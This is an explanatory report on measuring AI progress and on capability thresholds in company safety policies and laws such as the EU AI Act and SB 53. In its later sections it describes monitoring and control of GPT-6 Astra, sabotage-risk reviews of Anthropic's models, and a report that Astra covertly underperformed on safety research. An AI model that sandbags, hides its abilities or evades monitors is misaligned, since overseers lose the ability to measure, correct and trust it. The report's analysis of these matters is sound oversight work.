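Researchers can also use an index to detect a change in a trend. Ho and colleagues fit two straight lines to the scores of the leading models, using a program to choose the date at which the lines meet. They count the change as an acceleration if the second line is at least twice as steep as the first. In the historical data, the lines met in April 2024 and the second was 1.95 times as steep as the first, just below the threshold.

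The method's false-alarm rate averaged 38% in simulations, so it works best as a prompt for further investigation. If one period in five contained a real doubling and the method caught every one, 100 periods would produce 20 true alarms and about 30 false ones. Only about 40% of alarms would then be correct.

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) relied partly on AECI, a composite index that Anthropic uses internally. According to 凤凰网's *前OpenAI研究员改口* (2026), METR found that the company's models gained about 15 points a year on this index before October 2025 and about 29 a year since, which is 1.9 times as fast (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8). Under other assumptions about the difficulty of the tests, the estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9. METR guessed that AI was responsible for about 80% of the current speedup. Anthropic redacted most of the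 evidence that METR had found most informative, so outsiders cannot check how METR reached this guess.

The pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist offers a simpler explanation in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*. On Epoch AI's index, the acceleration of 2024 came from OpenAI's models, and Anthropic's progress sped up only in late 2025. Each company therefore sped up once, by a factor of about two. Anthropic's speedup could be the delayed effect of reinforcement learning for reasoning, a training method that rewards a model for successful answers and had already sped up OpenAI's progress.

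The data are too sparse to decide between these explanations, which lead to different forecasts. If Anthropic simply adopted a better training method later than OpenAI did, its scores should now rise at a higher but steady rate. If AI is increasingly doing the research, the rate should keep increasing.

Progress on an index may also speed up only on the kinds of task that developers are training for. Epoch AI suggests this as one reason progress on the WeirdML benchmark did not accelerate in 2024. Models get only five attempts to submit working code and have no outside tools, and recent reinforcement learning has not focused on these conditions.

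### Pretraining loss as a forecasting variable

In November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist proposed a measure that requires no test questions. Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, argues for tracking how well a model predicts text it has not seen. If a model assigns probability p to each piece of text that actually comes next, its loss over N pieces is

L = −(1/N) · Σ ln p

and its perplexity is e^L. A model that always gave the correct next piece a 50% chance would have a loss of about 0.69 and a perplexity of 2. Pretraining loss is this quantity after the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text, and before reinforcement learning.

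OpenAI published the loss of 13 models since GPT-3.5 on its own unpublished code. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) calculated for METR that this loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and has fallen by 0.156 a year since, which is 7.1 times as fast. If the loss is measured in natural logarithms, perplexity fell by about 2% a year before February 2026 and by about 14% a year after.

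The steep part of the trend covers only nine months, and extending it may be a mistake. gw (2026) argues in *gw's Shortform* that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years and then released the accumulated improvements together. In that case, the rate should drop once the company has caught up. Don't Worry About the Vase's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026) reports that the philosopher Toby Ord suspects a measurement error. The post expresses doubt about this but notes that OpenAI admits having little held-out data.

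Loss has real advantages over test scores. It changes by small amounts, nobody has to write harder questions as models improve, and Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, notes that it can forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining. Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, also points out that it leaves out everything a model gains from reinforcement learning. oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026) gives these examples from Anthropic's comparison:

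| Model | Pretraining loss | AECI score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | about 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | about 0.876 | 137 |

GPT-4.5 was the best of the four at predicting text, but it scored 12 points below o3. GPT-4o and o3 had almost the same loss, but their scores were 22 points apart. In *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, Lorica (2026) attributes this gap largely to reinforcement learning.

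The omission would have made a 2023 forecast badly wrong. According to Don't Worry About the Vase, the loss of OpenAI's models hardly changed in the almost three years between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2. But the two models are about 27 points apart on Epoch AI's index, a larger gap than between Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-5.

In 2026, by contrast, loss fell much faster, but Epoch AI's index and METR's capability index showed no comparable break. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) reports METR's tentative explanation that models differ in how well they use additional output.

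Loss is also hard to compare between companies. Anthropic and OpenAI each measure it on their own code, so only the slopes of their trends are comparable. A developer could even manipulate its model's loss. *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (Larsen, Lifland and Westover, 2026) notes that a company could build an extremely capable model that never used the letter Z. The model would predict ordinary text badly but be nearly as useful as one that used the letter.

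Loss seems better than test scores for forecasting one developer's next pretrained model. It is worse for forecasting what a finished system will be able to do, because no established formula converts loss into a set of skills.

### Milestones defined by a company's choice

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, tries to connect such trends to the events people care about. It defines its main milestones by what AI could replace:

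- Automated Coder: the leading AI company would rather lay off its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding.
- Superhuman AI Researcher: the company would rather rely only on AI researchers than have a team of the world's best human researchers without AI.
- Top-Expert-Dominating AI: AI is better than top human experts at virtually all tasks.

The first two definitions don't need a list of tasks, because a company making the choice would have to weigh everything the AI could and could not do. But no company will face this choice, so outsiders would have to guess what a company would prefer.

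The group also needs to know how far along a trend each milestone lies. Its original model used time horizons to forecast when the Automated Coder would arrive. In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) acknowledge that it is unclear which horizon corresponds to that milestone, or whether any finite one does. They now prefer "uplift", the factor by which AI speeds up a company's programmers. They estimate how quickly uplift minus one doubles and extend that trend. If AI now made programmers 1.5 times as fast, for example, two doublings would raise uplift minus one from 0.5 to 2, making programmers three times as fast.

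The AI Futures Project's forecast dates moved several times in 2026. Its *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved Daniel Kokotajlo's median date for the Automated Coder from late 2029 to mid-2028. In August, Kokotajlo, the member with the earliest dates, gave the Superhuman AI Researcher a 50% chance of arriving before 2029. By 10 November, the next update reported unanimous agreement that the Superhuman AI Researcher would probably arrive in 2027. It also gave Top-Expert-Dominating AI a 35% to 65% chance of arriving before 2028. Both forecasts assume that nobody deliberately slows development substantially.

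METR's assessment of Anthropic was the biggest reason for the change. From it, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, estimated that AI was already making overall progress 1.7 times as fast. This is about what METR's central figures imply, since 80% of a 90% speedup is 72%. Less than three months earlier, the group's most aggressive forecast had given such a speedup a chance of less than 4% by November. The group then dated the Superhuman AI Researcher in several ways:

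| Method | Forecast |
|---|---|
| Extend the recent improvement in AI's research judgement | July or September 2027 |
| Extend employees' reports of how much AI speeds up their work | Mid-2028 |
| Extend the share of research tasks that Anthropic has automated | Late 2027 |
| Extend the growth in uplift per point on Epoch AI's index | July or December 2027 |
| Keep only the runs of the group's full model that match the 1.7 estimate | February 2027 |

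The forecasts agree closely, but they are not independent. Several depend on the same few months of data, on employee reports, or on METR's estimate. If progress is only 1.1 times as fast, the lowest of METR's alternative figures, and AI accounts for 80% of the speedup, then AI's contribution would be about 1.08 instead of 1.7. The earlier forecast of less than 4% is a reason to question the new measurement as well as the old model.

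But these forecasts will be tested much sooner than those in the academic surveys. If companies still depend on their human researchers at the end of 2027, the central forecast will have been wrong, even if people disagree about how close AI came.

### Ten tasks and a deadline

Gary Marcus and Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI policy researcher, took a middle way between one level and one benchmark. In December 2024 they made a bet about whether AI would be able to do at least eight of ten tasks by the end of 2027, with a panel of judges to decide. Seven of the tasks are to:

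- follow the plot of a new film
- answer questions about a new novel
- write short biographies without making things up
- learn almost any new video game within hours
- write persuasive legal briefs without inventing cases
- write more than 10,000 lines of bug-free code from a plain description
- turn published mathematical proofs into a form that a computer can check

The other three are to write a book worthy of a Pulitzer Prize, write a screenplay worthy of an Oscar, and make a scientific discovery worthy of a Nobel Prize, all with little or no human help.

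This bet is easier to settle than one about AGI, because a sceptic and an optimist agreed on the tasks, the deadline and the number required. The tasks are also closer to real accomplishments than most benchmark questions. GPT-6 Astra's results on the ARC-AGI-3 games are relevant to the task about games, and its translation of the Navier–Stokes proof is relevant to the task about proofs. Neither result settles its task, because the bet's terms cover almost any game and arbitrary proofs.

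The bet requires AI to do eight of the ten tasks, so an AI that did everything except the three prize-worthy achievements would still need one of them, and those depend most on the judges' taste. The bet is also hard to extrapolate from. If AI could do three tasks one year and six the next, the count would not show how long the remaining four would take, because they may be much harder.

### From capability to output

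An accurate forecast of AI capability can still be a poor forecast of its effects. Transformer's *Against the METR graph* describes how people share the time-horizon graph to suggest that AI may soon replace a large proportion of knowledge workers. Programming is a good place to test that inference, because AI is strong at it and programmers' work leaves detailed records.

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He et al., July 2026) followed 802 developers at a company that had ordered them to double their output with AI. Proposed code changes per developer did double, and the share that the company later reversed did not rise. This is evidence that AI can greatly increase the amount of acceptable code. But it is hard to tell how much of the increase was useful, because developers can also meet such a target by splitting their work into smaller changes.

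MIT Sloan's *AI boosts worker productivity — but does that translate to final outputs?* (September 2026) reports that in a study by Demirer, Musolff and Yang, AI raised coding activity by up to 180%, but software releases rose by only 30% and downloads did not rise to match. At the top of that range, programmers did more than twice as much coding per release. Deciding what to build, testing it and finding users may not have sped up as much.

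Code that passes a test may still be unusable. A study summarised in METR's *Notes* found that software project maintainers would reject about half of the AI-written changes that passed the tests in SWE-bench Verified. Anthropic reported that its staff were merging eight times as much code per day as before AI. METR's Thomas Kwa calculated that individual researchers were plausibly more than twice as productive, a large gain but far less than eightfold.

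Both studies of programmers describe a period when companies were still adapting, so the gap between coding and releases could narrow. For now, anyone forecasting software releases should start from the trend in past releases and treat rising capability as a reason it might change.

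## Levels and tests in laws and company safety policies

A capability threshold is a level of ability at which a law or company policy requires some action. It works best if people can check whether a system has reached it, it triggers a stated duty, and it is hard to game. A speed limit meets all three conditions because the police can measure a car's speed, speeding carries a fixed fine, and a driver can't easily make a fast car look slow. AI thresholds rarely meet all three. Developers usually want high test scores, but when a high score would delay a product, they have a reason to want a low one, which a weak prompt or poor harness may be enough to produce.

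Levels of general ability are especially hard to use in rules. A law can use the levels of driving automation because they specify whether a person has to watch the road. "Expert AGI" doesn't specify a test or a duty, and the OECD's indicators inform policymakers but don't require anyone to act.

### The AGI clause between OpenAI and Microsoft

One contract tied money to a general level of AI capability. After Microsoft invested $1 billion in OpenAI in 2019, its licence to OpenAI's technology excluded anything that OpenAI's board judged to be AGI. The clause included no test for AGI, and OpenAI stood to gain from declaring it early.

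The Information reported in December 2024 that the two companies had since agreed that OpenAI would have achieved AGI once its systems could generate the maximum profits owed to its earliest investors, about $100 billion. Accountants can check past profits, but whether a system could generate future profits is a matter of judgement. Profits depend on prices and competition as well as ability.

In October 2025, OpenAI and Microsoft announced that an independent panel of experts would have to verify any declaration of AGI. Microsoft would keep its rights to OpenAI's models and products until 2032 even if the panel confirmed AGI, but its rights to OpenAI's confidential research methods would end on confirmation or in 2030, whichever came first. OpenAI would also share revenue with Microsoft until the panel confirmed AGI. OpenAI could no longer decide alone, but the announcement did not name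 the panel's members or the test they would use. The companies used an amount of computing power instead to set one limit on models that Microsoft might build with OpenAI's technology before AGI.

Microsoft and OpenAI dropped the AGI condition in April 2026. Microsoft's licence still lasts until 2032, and OpenAI's payments continue until 2030, up to a cap. Both dates are easy to check and impossible to game, but neither depends on what OpenAI's technology can do.

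### What became of Anthropic's AI Safety Levels

Anthropic introduced its AI Safety Levels (ASLs) in September 2023, in the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy. It modelled them on biosafety levels, which require stricter precautions in laboratories that handle more dangerous organisms. ASL-1 was for systems with no meaningful catastrophic risk, such as a chess program, and ASL-2 was for the language models of the time. ASL-3 was for models that substantially increased the risk of catastrophic misuse or showed early signs of autonomy. Anthropic left the higher levels to be defined later. According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, the company committed to pausing development and deployment if it could not put adequate protections in place before reaching the next level.

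Anthropic took this ladder apart in stages:

- In October 2024, it made "ASL" refer to sets of safeguards instead of models, and defined the capabilities that would require them separately. It also decided that an early ability to survive and copy itself without human help, which had been a trigger for stricter safeguards, did not justify ASL-3.
- In March 2025, it dropped a commitment to define the tests for each level before building models at the level below. It explained that capability thresholds "do not naturally come grouped in discrete levels".
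- In May 2025, it applied ASL-3 protections to Claude Opus 4, because it could not rule out that the model would help people with basic technical training to make chemical or biological weapons.
- In February 2026, it rewrote the policy and stopped using the levels to define future requirements.

Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in force in December 2026, still uses ASLs to describe protections already in place. For more capable models, it recommends that a developer make "a strong argument" that the risk of catastrophe is low, because Anthropic found fixed lists of controls too rigid. Outsiders can check whether a company has installed a listed control, but they need judgement to decide whether an argument is strong. Anthropic acknowledges that developers may disagree widely about what counts as good risk assessment.

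Anthropic has also changed what it promises. In its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025), it committed not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without measures to keep the risk acceptable. The current policy separates what Anthropic plans to do regardless of its competitors from recommendations for the whole industry, which it does not promise to follow alone. Anthropic argues that if careful developers paused while others continued, the least careful would set the pace. It still commits to delaying development as needed in some circumstances, such as when it has a highly capable model and clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one.

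### Separate thresholds for separate dangers

OpenAI sets its thresholds by type of danger. In OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework*, "High" capability could amplify existing ways of causing severe harm, while "Critical" capability could create unprecedented ones. The 2025 framework defines both levels for three categories:

| Category | High | Critical |
|---|---|---|
| Biology and chemistry | Helps people with basic technical training create known threats | Helps experts create highly dangerous new threats, or makes a threat without human help |
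| Cybersecurity | Automates attacks on reasonably well-defended targets, or finds and exploits useful flaws | Develops attacks on many well-defended critical systems without human help, or carries out new kinds of attack from a general goal |
| AI self-improvement | Helps as much as giving every OpenAI researcher a strong mid-career engineer as an assistant | Fully automates AI research, for example by improving models several times as fast as in 2024 |

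The duties depend on a model's level and on the category of capability. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* prohibits deploying a model rated High until safeguards sufficiently minimise the risk. A model rated Critical also needs safeguards during development, even if OpenAI never intends to release it. According to *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, High capability in biology requires protection against both theft and misuse, while High capability in AI self-improvement requires only security controls.

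Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) also sets levels by domain, including biological and other weapons, cyberattacks and harmful manipulation. At these Critical Capability Levels, a model could pose a heightened risk of severe harm without additional protections. Early-warning tests are meant to detect when a model is approaching a level. Version 3.1, from April 2026, added Tracked Capability Levels in some domains and combined the domains of misalignment and AI research. The analysis *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1* describes the new levels as an improvement, but criticises the framework for relying on the company's own judgement with little outside accountability.

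Company safety policies do not always address the weaknesses of testing. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* covers the policies of 12 companies. Eight included conditions for halting development, but only seven addressed elicitation, which means bringing out a model's full ability during a test.

### From a test result to a safeguard

OpenAI's handling of GPT-6 Astra shows how a threshold can work in practice. On 7 August 2026, almost four weeks before the model's release, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out that Astra had reached the Critical level in cybersecurity. It had come to this conclusion the night before, based on internal tests of coding and hacking and on expert assessments. OpenAI had rated earlier models, including GPT-5.6 Sol, as High.

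The definition of Critical requires working attacks on "many" well-defended real systems, but OpenAI does not specify how many. Even Astra's 100% score on ExploitBench could not prove that it met this definition, because a benchmark does not consist of well-defended real systems such as power grids and banks. OpenAI acted without that proof because it could not rule out the capability, which is a sensible standard when tests may miss a skill.

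In response to this conclusion, OpenAI paused internal work with Astra that did not meet stricter security requirements, restricted the model's access to networks and tools, and strengthened the protection of its weights (the values that make up the trained model). It also began monitoring all use of Astra with tools. According to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), detectors check the model's internal activity at every token and pass possible problems to more powerful automated investigators. Staff are expected to pause the activity if they can't establish within 30 minutes that a serious alert is false.

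Monitoring used about 20% as much computing power as the work being monitored. OpenAI also paused reinforcement learning on its latest models for two weeks and put its largest planned training run on hold. The delay was partly due to the threshold and partly a response to a separate security incident involving Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models.

The case is good evidence that a domain threshold can change what a company does before release, but weaker evidence that the rule itself determined the response. The 2025 framework required safeguards for Critical models but did not specify them, so OpenAI worked out many of the details after the warning. A company under more commercial pressure might have chosen weaker safeguards.

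### A threshold based on the rate of progress

Anthropic's threshold for automated AI research is harder to check. It is met if the company's models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at up to five times the cost, or if AI progress doubles in speed for reasons that plausibly include the automation of research. The new speed must be double both the expected rate and the fastest rate sustained over at least three generations of models without much help from AI.

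Doubling the rate means making two years of progress in one, which is different from doubling researchers' productivity. Anthropic gives the example of a year in which developers use three times as much computing power and make three times better use of it. Together, these improvements are worth

3 × 3 = 9

times as much computing power. At double the rate, a year would have to contain two such improvements:

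9 × 9 = 81

Applying this definition requires a capability scale with equal steps, which may not exist. METR estimated that the speedup at Anthropic was a factor of 1.9, but the estimate was too uncertain to show whether the speedup had reached 2. Anthropic revised the definition in April and July 2026. The July revision clarified that AI's contribution doesn't count if it only offsets a slowdown from other causes, since progress might then continue at the same rate.

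The company's judgements about this danger became less certain during the year. In February, Anthropic (2026) said that Claude Opus 4.6 did not cross an earlier version of the threshold, but that ruling it out required assessments "more subjective than we would like". METR (2026) found that the risk report from that month did not adequately support its conclusion about automated research. In November, METR agreed in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that catastrophic risk from the mid-July models was low, but considered it plausible that they had already crossed the early warning threshold.

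Five days later, Anthropic announced in a filing for investors that it had met its threshold. The filing, quoted in *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026), bases this on "what we expect from future models" and the company's overall rate of progress, not on its current models. A document published the day before had said that the new Claude Mythos 5.2 probably did not meet the threshold. Zinner points out that both can be true, because the document concerns a single model and the filing concerns where the company's research is heading.

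Anthropic's policy requires outside review of a heavily redacted risk report if the report covers a "highly capable" model, defined as one that crosses this threshold. The policy doesn't make clear whether review is required if only the company's rate of progress has crossed it. Anthropic has been using outside reviewers anyway.

Eadicicco (2026), in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*, reports that on 30 November Anthropic paused the general release of new advanced models so that its safety and security measures could keep up. The pause went beyond the measures Anthropic's policy lists for this threshold. The policy allows such a pause at any time, but reaching this threshold does not by itself require one.

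### METR's review of Anthropic's risk report

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) assesses the risk that the company's models could secretly sabotage its work and so make a later catastrophe more likely. It first claims that the models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, meaning the ability to do harm without being noticed. Later claims concern whether the models have harmful goals and whether safeguards would stop them.

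In October 2026, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes gave METR's view of this argument in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Their best guess was that the risk was low as of July 2026, as Anthropic had concluded, but they attributed this mainly to the models' limited capabilities rather than to safeguards or alignment training. They called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". Some examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public version made them think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. They were also not confident that METR's methods would detect a higher risk.

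A simplified formula shows how much such a conclusion depends on measuring capability. Let c be the probability that a model is capable of undetected sabotage, m the probability that it would attempt sabotage if it were capable, and s the probability that safeguards would then fail. The risk is

R = c · m · s

As an invented example, if m is 20%, s is 50% and c is 1%, the risk is 0.1%. If the tests have missed an ability and c is really 50%, the risk is 5%. Better safeguards or stronger evidence of good behaviour could bring the risk down again, but METR found these parts of Anthropic's case less convincing.

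Anthropic says its assessment could be too optimistic if models have stronger covert capabilities than it believes, if their abilities change suddenly as they grow, or if they recognise tests more often than it thinks. The third possibility is especially troubling because a model that recognises a test could deliberately do badly. GPT-6 Astra covertly underperformed on safety research, which shows that a low score does not necessarily mean a lack of ability.

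The conclusion also goes out of date quickly. If the length of tasks that models can complete doubles about every four months, the strongest models in November could complete tasks twice as long as July's strongest models could. An argument based on the models' weakness would have to be made again for the new models, though one based on good safeguards might still apply.

The review was fairly brief and based only on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted the review but made no redactions, and METR changed none of its conclusions before publication. METR's separate assessment of AI research at Anthropic involved much deeper access, but Anthropic redacted most of the key evidence, and in both cases readers have to trust the reviewers.

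In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026) argues that talk of auditing safety claims is premature because companies rarely make standardised claims that outsiders could prove false, and there are no settled methods for measuring whether a model might try to escape human control. Models may do well on alignment benchmarks only because training taught them to.

### Why laws count computing power and revenue

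Lawmakers have the same difficulty, so they often use stand-ins for capability, such as computing power and revenue. A developer knows roughly how much computing power a training run will use before it starts, and can count the operations without an agreed definition of intelligence. Revenue is even easier to check because companies already report it to tax authorities and investors.

| Law | Computing test | Other tests | Main duties |
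|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | More than 10^25 operations in training | The European Commission can also designate models using other criteria | Notify the Commission, test the model, reduce serious risks and report serious incidents |
| California's SB 53 | More than 10^26 operations, including later training | Annual revenue above $500 million for the strictest duties | Publish and follow a safety framework, and report critical incidents within 15 days |
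| New York's RAISE Act | More than 10^26 operations | Annual revenue above $500 million | Publish a safety framework and report critical incidents within 72 hours |

The European rules for general-purpose models have applied since August 2025, and SB 53 has been in force since January 2026. The RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (November 2026).

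Large developers now pass these computing thresholds quickly. A developer with 100,000 chips, each doing 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second, would reach the European threshold in about three days and the American one in about 29. The thresholds are therefore good for excluding universities and small companies but useless for distinguishing between leading models.

The main objection to counting computation is that developers keep finding ways to train equally capable models with less of it. If efficiency triples each year, as in Anthropic's example, a model that needs 10^26 operations now would need about 1.1 × 10^25 in two years. It would then be far below the American threshold and barely above the European one, although it would be just as dangerous. Ranking models by computation can also put them in the wrong order. GPT-4.5 was OpenAI's largest model when it came out, but o3 was more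 capable overall.

The EU deals with this partly by only presuming that a model above 10^25 operations has "high-impact capabilities", which the Act defines by comparison with the most advanced models. The developer can argue that the model poses no systemic risk, meaning a risk of large-scale harm across the EU. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold as posing systemic risk. It may consider the model's size, training data, types of input and output, benchmark results, autonomy, access to tools and how widely people use it. It presumes a major effect on the EU market if the model has at least 10,000 registered business users in the EU.

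These criteria could cover a small but dangerous model, but they are less predictable than a count of operations because the Act doesn't specify what benchmark score or level of autonomy would be enough. The Commission can change the computing threshold as technology improves, so it doesn't have to become obsolete.

The revenue test in California's SB 53 spares small companies from writing a long safety framework. This is a reasonable way to limit paperwork, but revenue is a poor measure of danger. A start-up could train a powerful model and give it away before earning anything. The test also uses revenue from the previous calendar year, so a company whose revenue rose from $100 million in 2026 to $5 billion in 2027 would not face the strictest duties until 2028. Until then, it would still have to report critical incidents if its model met the computing test.

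SB 53 uses proxies for capability only to decide which developers have to measure it. A large developer must describe the thresholds it uses to identify models that could pose a catastrophic risk, and it can be fined up to $1 million for failing to follow its own framework. This gives voluntary policies some legal force. GovAI says such policies served as a foundation for SB 53, the RAISE Act and the EU AI Act.

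Companies still write the thresholds, which is a weakness. SB 53 requires a developer to publish and justify any material change within 30 days but does not require a regulator to approve the new threshold. A vague framework is also harder to violate than a precise one, so fines could discourage companies from making their thresholds easy to check.

Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei (2026), goes further in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, proposing legislation to require testing and auditing, outside evaluators who work inside companies, and "speed limits" to prevent AI from fully taking over its own improvement. Evaluators with an employee's access could check much more than a regulator who reads a published report. But a speed limit would need a way to measure the speed of AI progress, and the difficulties with Anthropic's own threshold show how hard it would be to choose one.

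### One ladder or a list of dangers

A single ladder of levels is easy to understand and makes broken promises easy to notice. If a company has said it will not build level 4 models until certain protections are in place, journalists and employees can ask whether it kept its word. That is much harder with a long risk report. *Making sense of the misalignment risk model* says Anthropic's was 186 pages long in August.

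But a single scale of levels requires the same protections for unrelated risks. ASL-3 security was a response to two dangers, help with weapons and automated AI research. Anthropic decided in 2025 that neither justified protecting its models from theft by sophisticated insiders. It thought that people seeking weapons were more likely to get past a model's safeguards than to steal the model, and that the main danger from automated research was sabotage by the AI. Treating both dangers as "level 3" can lead to expensive protection against theft and too little protection against sabotage. A single general level can also lead to the two errors described earlier, missing a dangerous skill in a modest system and trusting a strong system with a job it is unsuited to.

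Domain thresholds let a company match each precaution to a danger, but they cover only the dangers the company lists. In *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, thezvi objects that OpenAI's framework covers only specific, named and measurable things that might go wrong. OpenAI removed persuasion from the framework in 2025 and said it would handle it through other policies. Later that year, Google DeepMind (2025) added a critical level for harmful manipulation and sharpened the definitions of its critical levels. Anthropic's table of thresholds has no row for cyberattacks, the danger that led OpenAI to restrict its work on Astra. Companies may still address dangers that their frameworks omit, but no threshold in those frameworks requires them to.

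It is probably better to use a broad measure to decide which models need attention and separate thresholds to decide which protections they need. The EU comes closest to this. It selects models by a computing threshold that isn't tied to any particular danger, then requires their developers to assess the risks. The voluntary code of practice that accompanies the Act names four risks (weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation and loss of control) and requires developers that sign it to search for others. They can't ignore a danger just because it isn't on the list, but they do the searching themselves.
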